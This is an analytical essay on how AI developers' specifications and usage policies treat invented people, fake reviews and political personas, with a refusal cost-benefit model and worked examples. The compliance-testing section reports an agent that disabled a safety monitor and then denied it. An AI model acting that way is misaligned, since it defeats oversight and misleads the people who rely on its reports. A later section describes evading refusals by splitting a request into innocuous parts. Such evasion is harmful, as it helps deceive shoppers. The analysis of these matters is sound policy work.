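OpenAI settles some of these conflicts with a "chain of command". The October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* (2025) ranks "root" rules highest, and nobody can override them. Rules that OpenAI sets for particular products rank next, followed by instructions from developers who build on the model, and then instructions from users. Guidelines rank lowest, and the model can set them aside when the context calls for it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026)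 and found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

OpenAI gives developers broad latitude partly because it expects those who impose overly restrictive rules on their users to lose out to competitors. That competition protects users who can switch to another product, but not shoppers, who aren't customers of the writing tool and may not know that anyone used one.

So GPT should write the testimonial unless a higher rule forbids it. Root rules are meant, among other things, to stop the model from breaking the law, and Mowshowitz reports that the new text puts more emphasis on "violating applicable laws". The cream-maker would break American law by publishing the testimonial. But GPT would only have written a draft, and the previous section explained why it is doubtful that software "creates" a fake review in the legal sense. A reader of the Spec could reasonably conclude either that GPT must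 refuse or that only the cream-maker would be breaking the law.

GPT's responsibility is clearer when it acts as an agent with access to the shop's website and posts the review itself. Mowshowitz describes a new note that GPT should not get around prohibitions by delegating or acting indirectly, so it shouldn't have another program post the review either. Under another new passage, GPT should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a test. An agent posting reviews from invented customers therefore shouldn't assume that the shop is a simulation.

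Under the new Spec, GPT should also consider how a user might respond to "relevant information" and "overlooked consequences". This could help when small sellers don't know that fake testimonials are illegal. GPT could tell the cream-maker about the law and offer to draft an email asking real customers for their opinions. In Mowshowitz's reading, though, OpenAI wants GPT to warn people about a bad decision and then let them make it. The Spec's example is an angry email that the sender may regret. That approach makes sense when a mistake mostly hurts the user who makes it, but Maria's testimonial hurts shoppers, who never see the warning.

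### What survives from the 2025 text

Earlier versions were more explicit about what the model should leave to others. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the "Stay in bounds" section of the February 2025 version was meant to cover "all the reasons we intend for our models to refuse" a request. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI left scams and spam mainly to its usage policies, reasoning that the harm lies in how people use the text after the model generates it.

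Because of these two choices, a model that wrote Maria's testimonial might have fully followed its specification, even though the customer who published it broke OpenAI's usage policy.

In October 2025, OpenAI also told the model to assume good intentions and not to question users about their purpose in order to decide whether to refuse. This is reasonable, because a designer who wants filler text shouldn't have to justify it and a dishonest seller can lie, so the question would mostly burden honest people. But the assumption should matter only when the purpose is unclear, and a cream-maker who has said that the testimonial will go on a live product page has largely made it clear.

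The October 2025 text barred political persuasion designed to manipulate specific people or groups but allowed persuasive political material for a broad audience. This is the wrong test for Maria, the invented nurse who changes sides. It would bar her message if it were tailored to nurses but could allow the same message for the general public, although she is invented in both cases.

The basis of the political rule is still in place. In its "red-line principles", OpenAI promised in 2025 not to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" or for eroding participation in civic processes. Mowshowitz reports that the red lines haven't changed. A request for GPT to produce hundreds of invented voters would conflict with this principle because of its scale, whoever the audience was.

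Usage policies still deal with scams and spam, as the next pages of OpenAI's rules show. GPT is probably still meant to presume good intentions too, since Mowshowitz found the new Spec "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one. But a new subsection, "consider context carefully", explains how GPT should use earlier conversations, memories and other evidence of what people want. If the cream-maker mentioned last week that it hadn't sold any jars yet, GPT can work out without asking that Maria isn't a customer.

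### Examples that are too easy

The Model Spec gives some of its guidance through examples of requests and good responses. Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have "overdetermined answers", meaning the right response is obvious for several reasons, so neither the model nor a human reader learns what to do when those reasons conflict.

It is clear without an example that GPT may describe a character for a novel, and that it shouldn't write fifty five-star reviews for a seller to post under different names. A request for one convincing testimonial is harder to judge, because a designer with a mock-up and a seller with a product page might ask for it in the same words. An example of this request would be useful if it explained which additional fact should change the answer, such as a mention of the launch date or of a client who will review the draft.

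Easy examples clarify what a rule means and let a developer test whether a model gets at least the obvious cases right. But hard examples matter more in a document that relies on values and judgement than in a list of prohibitions, because a list of values shows GPT what to weigh but not how much weight to give each one. Mowshowitz already listed conflicts between rules at the same level as a worry in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version.

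### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's equivalent document is its constitution for Claude, which it published in January 2026. It explains Anthropic's reasons at length and relies mostly on Claude's character and judgement. Mowshowitz contrasts this with OpenAI's "deontological principles and rules of action", which define right conduct by what the model does. He thinks the October revision widened the difference.

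The constitution holds Claude to a stricter standard of honesty than most people apply to themselves. Claude should basically never lie to anyone it interacts with, and this includes white lies. The standard applies only to sincere assertions, in which Claude states in its own voice that something is true. Claude can write lines in a play or argue one side of a debate without violating it, because these are performative assertions, which both sides know are not Claude's own views.

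Claude doesn't lie to the cream-maker by writing "My eczema cleared in three weeks" for them. The sentence is performative, because both of them know that Claude isn't describing its own experience.

Anthropic wants Claude to decide whether to help with other people's deception by applying its harm-avoidance principles and Claude's broader values. Claude should consider how likely, severe and widespread the harm would be, and whether Claude would cause it directly or help somebody else cause it. Because Claude usually can't verify who is asking, it should also imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the best response for the whole group. For example, requests for filler text in a mock-up would come mostly from designers, while almost everyone asking for fifty reviews to post on a shopping site would want to deceive shoppers.

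Under the constitution, Claude should also behave like a conscientious professional, which includes not deceiving third parties on behalf of the people it works for. Maria's testimonial closely fits that description, since the cream-maker gives the instruction and shoppers are the third parties. This standard is a more direct reason to refuse than anything in OpenAI's five values, but Claude still has to use judgement in applying it and recognise that the testimonial is meant for real shoppers.

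### Honest models and other people's lies

Both developers therefore distinguish a model's own honesty from how people use what it writes. This distinction makes sense because if every false sentence a model wrote counted as a lie, an honest model couldn't write a novel, play a difficult customer in staff training or draft the examples in a lesson about fake reviews.

But the separation leaves the more harmful deception under the looser rule. Claude is almost never allowed to tell a user that a dull poem is wonderful, but it decides case by case whether to invent a medical recovery that thousands of shoppers will read about. The invented recovery would mislead more people than the false praise, and the shoppers couldn't ask Claude for a franker opinion as the poet could.

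The stricter rule applies again when the model itself talks to the public. Suppose the cream-maker has Claude run the account in Maria's name and reply to her followers. Anthropic lets companies give Claude a different name and personality, but Claude must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. So if a follower sincerely asks Maria whether she is real, Claude should not say that she is human. This rule doesn't protect someone who reads the same story in an advert, because they aren't talking to Claude.

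### What customers may not do

Usage policies should close this gap, since they cover what people do with the output. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation". Publishing a testimonial from an invented customer is deceit by any ordinary reading, but the policy doesn't mention fake reviews, sock puppets or undisclosed generated people.

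OpenAI's rules used to be more specific. In 2023, its list of banned activities included "fake review generation", as a form of fake grassroots support. By November 2025 that wording had gone, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* already contained the present clause on deceit and impersonation. A short, general ban can cover more than a list of examples, including new kinds of deception. But an agency that considers generated customers a normal advertising technique may not think of them as deceit.

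Two other parts of the policy address related problems but do not cover this one. OpenAI prohibits using a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity", but Maria is invented, so there is no one to ask for consent. Customers also may not state or imply that an AI itself holds professional credentials. An advertiser that uses a generated doctor to recommend supplements online could reply that it presented the doctor as a human and never claimed that an AI had qualifications, though it would be admitting deceit.

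OpenAI is much more explicit in two narrower documents. The first, a help page called *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, explains what the ban on political campaigning means. Its examples of prohibited uses include "fake endorsements, fake testimonials, fake voter letters, fake comments", along with deceptive synthetic media. These examples describe Maria the nurse almost exactly, and the ban applies to every user, whether or not they work for a campaign.

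The page is also stricter than the Model Spec about political persuasion. Campaigns may use the model for internal memos, research and speeches that a person will deliver, but nobody may use it to create campaign messages at scale, even if a human reviews each one. OpenAI says the ban is meant to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI. A model could follow its specification by writing a persuasive article for a general audience, while a customer who turns that article into thousands of posts breaks the usage policy.

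The second document, OpenAI's *Commerce policies*, covers merchants who sell through ChatGPT's shopping features. It forbids them to use "fake reviews, fabricated endorsements" or inflated follower counts. The rule applies to the merchant's marketing, so it shouldn't matter which company's software wrote the reviews. OpenAI therefore explicitly bans fake reviews for merchants who sell through ChatGPT, but not for customers who use its models to sell elsewhere.

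Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 prohibits deceptive content "such as fake reviews, comments, or media", which is the clearest ban on Maria's testimonial among the large developers. Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy of December 2024 doesn't mention reviews, but it prohibits deceptively claiming that generated content "was created solely by a human".

Image companies tend to write more general rules. Midjourney's terms forbid customers to use its images to deceive or defraud anyone, or to mislead people about where the images came from. Adobe's guidelines for its generative tools prohibit misleading or deceptive content that could lead to real-world harm.

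| Provider | Fake reviews | Impersonation | Sock puppets | Undisclosed generated people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Covered by "deceit, fraud, scams, spam"; named only for politics and ChatGPT merchants | "Impersonation"; also a real person's likeness without consent | Covered by "deceit"; "astroturfed activity" named for politics | Not named |
| Anthropic | "Fake reviews, comments, or media" | Prohibited | Prohibited when used to fake public support | Customers may not pass the model off as a human in conversation |
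| Google | Covered by "frauds, scams, or other deceptive actions" | "Impersonating an individual (living or dead) without explicit disclosure" | Covered by "other deceptive actions" | Prohibited to claim that a human made the content, in order to deceive |
| Midjourney | Covered by its general ban on deceiving people | The same general ban | The same general ban | Prohibited to mislead people about a picture's nature or source |
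| Adobe | Covered if the deception could cause real-world harm | The same | The same | The same |

Google's clause on impersonation, like most laws on deepfakes, covers only real people, because an individual "living or dead" has to have existed. Its clause on human-made content can also apply to invented people, but a seller who says nothing about how it made Maria's picture has not obviously claimed that a photographer took it. Midjourney's wording is broader, since people can mislead others by leaving things out.

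Most of these policies therefore allow the unnamed woman in the cream advert, provided her skin doesn't look better than the cream could make it. Neither OpenAI nor Google generally requires customers to tell viewers that a person in an advert is generated. A cream-maker in New York could comply with OpenAI's policy and still break the state's disclosure law. OpenAI warns customers in general terms that its rules are "no substitute for legal requirements".

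### Testing whether models comply

Developers don't claim that their models follow these rules perfectly. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. The company had made the same admission a year earlier. The failures can include dishonesty by the model itself. Constantin adds that OpenAI disclosed, a week before the new Spec appeared, that an agent had taken out a safety monitor and later denied it.

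The first systematic outside audit was *SpecEval* (2025), by Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, which tested 16 models from six developers. It worked as follows:

1. The researchers broke the developers' published specifications into more than 100 separate statements about how a model should behave.
2. For each statement, a language model wrote requests designed to test it.
3. The audited models answered the requests.
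4. Other models, including the developer's own, judged whether each answer followed the statement.

A developer's models should at least follow its rules as judged by another of its own models. When they don't, the company can hardly blame an outsider's misreading of those rules. The audit used this test and still found compliance gaps of up to 20%. It is more than a year old, and newer models have replaced those it tested, so the figure doesn't show how today's models behave.

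This method can miss violations because a model and its judge may make the same mistakes, particularly if the same company trained both. For example, if a model treats an invented testimonial as harmless filler when writing it, a related model may do the same when grading the answer.

OpenAI released its own test suite on 25 March 2026. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe it as a way to measure how well models follow the Model Spec, which they call "a north star". In a companion piece published the same day, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI calls the Spec its "formal framework for model behavior". Regular tests against a public document are valuable because they let outsiders compare what the company promised with what its models do.

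But a test of compliance counts a behavior as a failure only if the rules forbid it. Under the October 2025 text, which left scams mainly to usage policies, a model could write a fake review and still score well. Models could therefore score higher, by following the Spec better, without writing fewer fake reviews.

To measure that, researchers would have to ask current models directly for invented customers, using pairs of requests that differ only in purpose, such as a testimonial for a mock-up and the same testimonial for a live shop. They could then see whether a model refuses both, which would make it useless to the designer, or accepts both, which would mean ignoring what the seller had told it. Neither *SpecEval* nor OpenAI's suite was built around that comparison.

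Rytr's reviews and the Zurich experiment are the best evidence that models have supplied invented people, though the models involved are now old. These cases can't be used to calculate a refusal rate, because nobody recorded how many similar requests the models turned down.

### Closing accounts

Developers rely on monitoring as well as on the model's answers, because an account's history can reveal misuse that a single request doesn't. A request for one review of a moving company looks innocent, even if the same subscriber has generated 83,000 of them.

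OpenAI used to check more in advance. According to the change log in its usage policies, in February 2021 it clarified a ban on tools for generating tweets and Instagram posts, and for a time it reviewed developers' applications. In November 2022 it stopped requiring developers to register their applications and turned to automated and manual monitoring for violations. Reviewing every application would be impractical for a company with so many customers. The drawback of the change is that enforcement usually starts after somebody has already used the output.

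OpenAI's threat reports describe some of this enforcement. The February 2026 report covered banned accounts linked to romance scammers, influence operations and Chinese law enforcement. According to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026), one influence operation was a smear campaign against Japan's first woman prime minister. Operators of the banned accounts posed as a dating agency, law firms and US officials, among others.

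The operators also used other tools, including social media accounts. Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) mentions a small set of accounts, probably from China, that asked for information about people in the US and for guidance on face-swapping software. OpenAI can close a ChatGPT account, but it can't take down a fake profile written with it or stop the operator from using another company's model.

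In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) announced bans on accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. Starting from AI-generated social media posts, investigators found a website with copied and misattributed academic work, an index that rated Russia favourably, and efforts to hide the operators' Russian origins. No single request for a post about sovereignty would have revealed any of this. The institute was an invented institution more than an invented person, but it relied on the same false claim of independence as the account in Maria's name.

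OpenAI thinks the campaign reached fairly small audiences. The company chooses which of the cases it detects to publish, so readers can't tell from its reports what share of deceptive accounts it catches. The reports do show that OpenAI closes accounts and has applied its ban on deceit to people who pretend to be someone else.

The cases in these summaries involve foreign influence, organised fraud and impersonation of officials. An ordinary business that invents a customer to promote a decent product is much harder to spot. It may use the model only once, to write three sentences about eczema, and publish them beside a picture from another company's tool. Nothing in the account's activity would look unusual, so OpenAI would probably learn about Maria only if a shopper, a competitor or a regulator complained.

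## Which requests should a model accept, mark or refuse?

A model should usually agree to invent a realistic person, but it should refuse when the request shows that the user wants an audience to falsely believe that the person exists or had an experience. When a request is innocent but the result could mislead someone later, the model can mark the result with a visible notice, a hidden signal or obvious placeholder text. Some people would instead have models restrict realistic invented people by default, and others would have models generate them freely and leave misuse to the law and the platforms. The choice depends mainly on how many similar requests end in deception and how many of those deceptions a refusal would stop.

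### Restrict realistic people by default

The philosopher Daniel Dennett wanted the law to forbid both creating "counterfeit people" and passing them along. His 2023 essay in *The Atlantic*, quoted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, called them "the most dangerous artifacts in human history". The blog Philosophical Disquisitions explains that he objected to AI systems that pass for people, whether or not they copy anyone real.

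Dennett's political reason was that democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed (quoted in Wadler, 2023, *The Problem with Counterfeit People*). He feared that powerful people would use these systems to control the public's attention by exploiting its fears. A second reason applies more directly to Maria. The journalist Tom Chatfield describes the worry that if anyone can create a convincing person at will, people can no longer assess one another's claims and experiences together (reproduced in jmason, 2026).

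The comparison with counterfeit money helps explain why someone might ban making fake people and not just using them for fraud. A forged banknote makes every genuine one slightly less trustworthy, so the police don't wait for the forger to spend it. Each invented patient like Maria, if not disclosed as invented, could make real eczema patients slightly harder to believe, even if the cream is good. Gary Marcus's *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans* renewed Dennett's call three years later, when faking a person's appearance cost almost nothing.

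A complete ban would rule out the photo on the novel's cover. A milder rule would allow realistic people once the user had shown that the use was harmless. For example, an image tool could draw people in an obviously illustrated style by default, and produce photorealistic ones only for accounts with a known business and a stated project. This puts the burden of proof on the user rather than the developer, who usually doesn't know how the picture will be used.

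A novelist can't prove that a portrait will stay on a book cover, and a dishonest seller can claim to be a novelist. A tool that relies on users' stated purposes will stop only those who admit to a bad one, but requiring contracts and page proofs will make many people with harmless projects give up.

### Judge the request

Anthropic has come closest among large developers to publishing a method for judging requests. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes Claude's decisions as "more like policies than individual choices", and illustrates this with 1,000 people who all ask which household chemicals make a dangerous gas. Most are curious or want to stay safe, so Claude can tell them what not to mix. It should be more hesitant if asked for detailed instructions for making the gas at home, since that wording suggests a different group of people is asking.

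A stated purpose can also change the answer. In another of Anthropic's examples, Claude should explain how to whittle a knife, but not to someone who wants to kill their sister with it. Similarly, a model can accept a plain request for a portrait of a woman holding a jar. It should refuse if the user adds that the portrait is for the customer reviews page of a shop that hasn't sold anything yet, because the reviews would be fake.

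This gives a fairly simple test for requests involving invented people. The model refuses if the request asks for a false claim that someone exists or had an experience, and makes clear that the user wants an audience to believe it. Without the second condition, the model would have to refuse to write novels, which are full of false claims about people who don't exist. The test isn't in Anthropic's constitution, but it follows from the company's reasoning.

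Users can lie about their purpose. Anthropic says that someone who gives false context to get help takes on at least part of the responsibility for the harm, which is a reasonable way to assign blame but doesn't protect the shopper. The test therefore works mainly on people who are open about what they want. There may be many of them, because a seller who considers invented customers a normal marketing technique has no reason to hide the plan. The Danish companies, for instance, ran their adverts publicly under their own names.

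### Generate freely

The case for unrestricted generation draws on the dispute over Rytr, the review-writing tool. In his dissent, Ferguson listed pencils, paper, printers and billboards as things people could use to deceive consumers, and said almost every technology since the sharpened stick has some illegal use. When the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr, it said consumers benefit from new tools even though almost all of them have illegal uses. Paul Lekas, writing for the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, likewise distinguished tools designed for deception from general ones like Rytr's.

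These arguments don't excuse the person who deceives. Two days after his dissent, Ferguson (2024) told an international network of consumer protection agencies that the FTC should act when someone uses a deepfake to fake an endorsement. He was also discussing when the law may punish a supplier, and a company can refuse to supply things that are legal to supply. Anyone who argues that models should generate freely has to go further than Ferguson and show that refusals do more harm than good.

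The main reason to think so is that regulators and platforms can judge the finished advert by reading the caption, asking for the customer records and hearing the seller's explanation. Designers who only need a mock-up then don't have to justify their requests to a model. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec gave this view some support, since it aimed to maximise users' freedom where that was safe and accepted that a model's behaviour can't deal with every risk.

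However, regulators and platforms act late or not at all. The FTC has brought few public cases under its reviews rule, and nobody has established who ran the TikTok accounts of invented Trump supporters. Even a successful case usually comes after shoppers have paid.

### When does refusing do more good than harm?

The trade-off becomes clearer with four quantities:

- p is the share of similar requests that end in deception;
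- s is the share of those deceptions that a refusal would actually stop;
- H is the harm of each deception;
- B is the benefit of each legitimate use.

Refusing all such requests does more good than harm only if

p × s × H > (1 − p) × B

The left side is the harm prevented per request, and the right side is the benefit lost. Dividing both sides by p × s × B shows how large H must be compared with B:

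H / B > (1 − p) / (p × s)

Suppose 1,000 people ask for a bare portrait of a woman with a jar, and 3% of them go on to deceive someone (p = 0.03). If refusal prevents half of those deceptions (s = 0.5), refusing everyone stops 15 of the 30 and turns away 970 honest users. That is about 65 honest users for every deception stopped, so refusing is worthwhile only if each deception does more than about 65 times as much harm as each honest use does good.

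Now suppose that 1,000 people ask for a named customer with a quotation about her recovery, and that 60% of these requests end in deception. If s is still 0.5, refusal prevents 300 deceptions and turns away 400 honest users. For refusal to be worthwhile, the harm of each deception needs to be only about 1.3 times the benefit of each honest use.

The table shows how many times larger than B the harm must be for different values of p and s.

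| Share ending in deception (p) | Refusal stops 10% of them | Refusal stops 50% | Refusal stops 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 323 | 65 | 36 |
| 0.10 | 90 | 18 | 10 |
| 0.60 | 6.7 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

As a rough example, suppose that a fake testimonial leads 100 people to spend $30 each on the cream. If they lose 12 cents per dollar, as in the shopping experiment with fake reviews, the harm is $360. Suppose also that an honest user gains $20 from each request, perhaps in saved time. The harm is then 18 times the benefit, which is enough to justify refusing the request for the named customer but far too little to justify refusing the one for the portrait. With these amounts and s at 0.5, refusal does more good than harm when more than one request in ten ends in deception.

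All these numbers are illustrative, and nobody has published a value of p for requests like these. Developers usually measure misuse as a share of everything people ask. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) looked at 250,000 conversations and found requests that broke the company's election integrity policies in about 0.002% of them. Even if all of these were among the 0.51% of conversations specifically about elections or voting, they would make up only about one in 250 of the election conversations.

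A model can't use either percentage to decide how to answer someone who asks for fifty invented voters, because such requests could be extremely rare and still nearly always have a dishonest purpose. To estimate p, a developer would have to collect similar requests and find out what people did with the results, but it often can't see that.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula allows for deceivers who switch to another tool, but it assumes that every honest user who is refused loses the whole benefit. If half of the honest users would also find another tool, the harm has to be only about 32 times the benefit to justify refusing the portrait, and about 0.7 times to justify refusing the named customer. People who argue that refusals are pointless because other tools exist should therefore accept that honest users also lose less from refusals than it seems.

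H is an average, so it can be low even when a few outcomes are terrible. An invented customer of a photo app might cost buyers a few dollars, while an invented cancer patient could persuade someone to give up treatment. Anthropic wants Claude to decline some tasks even if only one user in a million would misuse them, and to help with others even if most users have bad intentions, because those tasks could do little harm. This is a reason to treat invented patients' stories of medical recovery as a separate group with a much larger H.

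How directly the model causes the harm also matters. Anthropic considers a locksmith who breaks into a house more culpable than one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar. A model that draws a portrait is more like the teacher, while an AI agent that writes a review and posts it on the shop's website is more like the locksmith who breaks in. The agent should therefore refuse at a lower value of p.

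Some harms are spread too widely to appear in any single case. Fifty fake reviews may slightly reduce trust in thousands of real customers, and Dennett worried about this kind of damage. H could include it only if someone could estimate it.

The value of p can also change once people know the rule. If models refuse to write a "customer" but will write a "character", some sellers will start asking for characters, and p will rise among the requests that models accept. A developer would have to keep checking whether the wording still separates honest users from dishonest ones.

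The formula compares full help with none, but a model can often refuse only part of a request and offer something useful instead. Suppose this preserves 80% of the benefit for honest users while stopping just as many deceptions. The harm needed to justify refusing then falls by a factor of five, to about 13 times the benefit for the portrait and less than 0.3 times the benefit for the named customer. This is a good reason for Claude to consider alternatives to outright refusal in borderline cases, as Anthropic asks it to.

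### Eight requests

A model that generated freely would accept all eight requests below. The other two approaches often lead to the same decision, but the user has to show different things under each.

| Request | Restrict by default | Judge the request | Useful alternative or addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A face and life story for a novel's character | Accept with evidence of the book | Accept | A credit line for the generated cover |
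| "Maria, 42" as filler on a draft website | Accept with evidence of the mock-up | Accept and mark | Filler text that nobody could mistake for a real quotation |
| A research persona for product design | Accept, perhaps with a drawn face | Accept and mark | A profile that separates findings from guesses |
| An unnamed woman in a skin-cream advert | Accept only if the advertiser shows that she won't mislead buyers | Accept and mark | Wording for the disclosure |
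| Fifty customer reviews for a shop | Refuse | Refuse | A message inviting every past customer to write one |
| A labelled AI influencer who says the cream cleared her eczema | Accept the character; refuse the claim | Accept the character; refuse the claim | A script that reports real test results |
| A nurse who has changed sides, for a campaign | Refuse | Refuse | Speaking notes for a real supporter |
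| A survivor's true testimony with a generated face | Accept only with proof of the testimony | Accept and mark | A sentence explaining the changed face |

A model should readily accept the novelist's request, even when the story involves deception. If a character runs a fake-review business, the model can write a few of her reviews. But a novelist would not need fifty reviews of a real, named product, ready to paste into a shop's website. Anthropic warns that some people use creative work as a shield in this way.

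The designer needs filler text of a realistic length to see whether the testimonial fits the page, but the page might go live with Maria, the invented customer, still on it. A quotation that reads "Sample text: a real customer describes how long she used the cream and what changed" fills the same space, and anyone who publishes it by accident will notice quickly. If the client needs to see a finished-looking page, the model can write a natural quotation and put "Sample customer" in place of the name.

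A research persona is a short profile of an invented user that helps a design team keep a particular kind of customer in mind. For the skin cream, it might describe Aisha, a 34-year-old hairdresser with eczema on her hands, who needs a jar she can open with wet fingers. Aisha is useful because asking whether she could manage the lid is more concrete than asking whether it is accessible.

The team knows that Aisha, the hairdresser in the profile, is invented, but colleagues who join later may treat details such as her wet fingers as research findings. The model can ask for interview notes, base the profile on them, and mark everything else as an assumption. If there are no notes, it can add a list of questions for real hairdressers. It should refuse if the company asks it to quote Aisha to investors as a satisfied customer.

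The unnamed person in the advert is also acceptable in most cases. The image tool can add a hidden mark, and a chatbot can mention that some places require a notice and suggest the wording. The answer changes if the advertiser asks for skin that looks "completely healed by the cream", because the advertiser would be using the picture to make a claim about the product. The advertiser could instead use photographs from a real trial, or show the jar without a person.

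The request for fifty reviews is the clearest case for refusal. Holyoak defended Rytr partly because users could edit its drafts, but however much the seller edited these reviews, the customers would still be invented.

The seller lacks customer feedback, and a model can help collect it. It can write a short message to everyone who bought the cream, including people who may have disliked it, with neutral questions such as "What did you use it for?" and "What, if anything, changed?" It can then correct the spelling in the replies without adding to them. A shop with no customers yet could give jars to testers who agree to say they got them for free. If the user is testing software that detects fake reviews, the model can write examples about a made-up product and tag each one as synthetic.

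If everyone knows that the labelled AI influencer is generated, she isn't counterfeit, and most of Dennett's objection no longer applies. But viewers may still believe that the cream cleared somebody's eczema, a problem that focusing on realistic people misses. The model can therefore create the character but decline to write the line about eczema. She could instead present test results, if the company has any, or read out a real customer's words and say whose they are.

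The campaign's supporter must be a real person. The model can write an appeal asking nurses who have changed their minds to get in touch, and prepare interview questions and speaking notes for anyone who replies. It can also help the campaign make its argument in its own name. Some developers restrict campaign work more tightly, so a model may have to decline these alternatives too.

Demanding proof could do the most damage when a charity wants a generated face for a real survivor, because the charity might have to reveal her identity to the company whose tool was supposed to help hide it. A model can't verify her story anyway, but it can leave her words exactly as the charity supplied them and provide the notice about her face. If the charity asks it to add details to make the story more moving, the model should refuse that part, since she would appear to describe things that never happened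 to her.

### Can't people get round the refusals?

Someone who wants to deceive shoppers can ask for the portrait without a caption and add "Maria, 42" later. This is a good reason not to refuse portraits, but the model can still refuse to write the caption. Refusing will stop few people, because they can type "my eczema cleared in three weeks" themselves in a few seconds. But even if it stops only one deception in ten, the table shows that refusing is the better choice when the harm is more than about seven times the benefit. In the skin-cream example, the harm was 18 times the benefit.

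Refusals should stop a larger share of deceptions when the user wants many invented customers, because the model mainly contributes volume and variety. Writing fifty different reviews by hand takes hours, and sellers tend to repeat themselves, as the supposed customers of the Chicago repair company did.

A user can also split a request into harmless-looking parts. They might ask for a portrait in one message, a name and age in the next, and three cheerful sentences about eczema in the third. Anthropic suggests that thinking in terms of policies helps Claude to notice this, and a model can consider the whole conversation before it answers the third message. But it can't see the whole request if the user gets the picture from one company and the words from another.

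Neither company can then judge the combined result, so most of the responsibility passes to the services, platforms and regulators that see it. Anthropic tells Claude that it doesn't need to behave as if it were "the last line of defense", because other safeguards exist. This advice is sensible as long as those safeguards work.

The objection about small businesses deserves more sympathy. A large brand can pay an agency and has thousands of customers to quote, while a new cream-maker may be one person with no reviews. Unnecessary refusals would hurt that person most. If she pastes in a real customer's rambling email and asks for a two-sentence version, refusing because the request contains the word "testimonial" protects nobody. Anthropic says Claude should never treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe, and it lists refusing reasonable requests over unlikely harms among the mistakes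 it wants Claude to avoid.

Small businesses don't need invented customers, though. A model can help them with what they do need, which is photographs, product descriptions and a way to collect their first reviews. A refusal may also keep an inexperienced seller from breaking the law. An honest cream-maker is a small business too, and loses sales when a competitor invents fifty satisfied patients.

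The last objection is that refusals by Claude or GPT would not have much effect on a determined operator, because open-weight models will remain available and she can use one to produce as many invented customers as she likes. Anyone can download these models and run them on their own computer, where the developer can't monitor requests and the user can often remove the model's tendency to refuse.

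Many people are less determined and use whatever tool they already have, and some will accept a useful alternative rather than learn to install another model. The formula also shows that refusing can be worthwhile even if it doesn't stop most deceptions. If 95% of requests for fifty reviews end in deception and refusal stops only a tenth of those, refusing is still worthwhile when each deception does more than about half as much harm as each legitimate use does good.

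Anthropic has another reason for refusing, which doesn't depend on how many deceptions a refusal prevents. It says that unhesitatingly giving a user instructions for making dangerous gases "isn't in line with" Claude's character, even if the user could find the instructions elsewhere. A human copywriter might likewise decline to invent patients, knowing that a less scrupulous colleague will take the job. This is a respectable reason to refuse, but it doesn't help a shopper who believes the colleague's advert. Much then depends on whether the platform removes the advert and whether a regulator pursues the seller.
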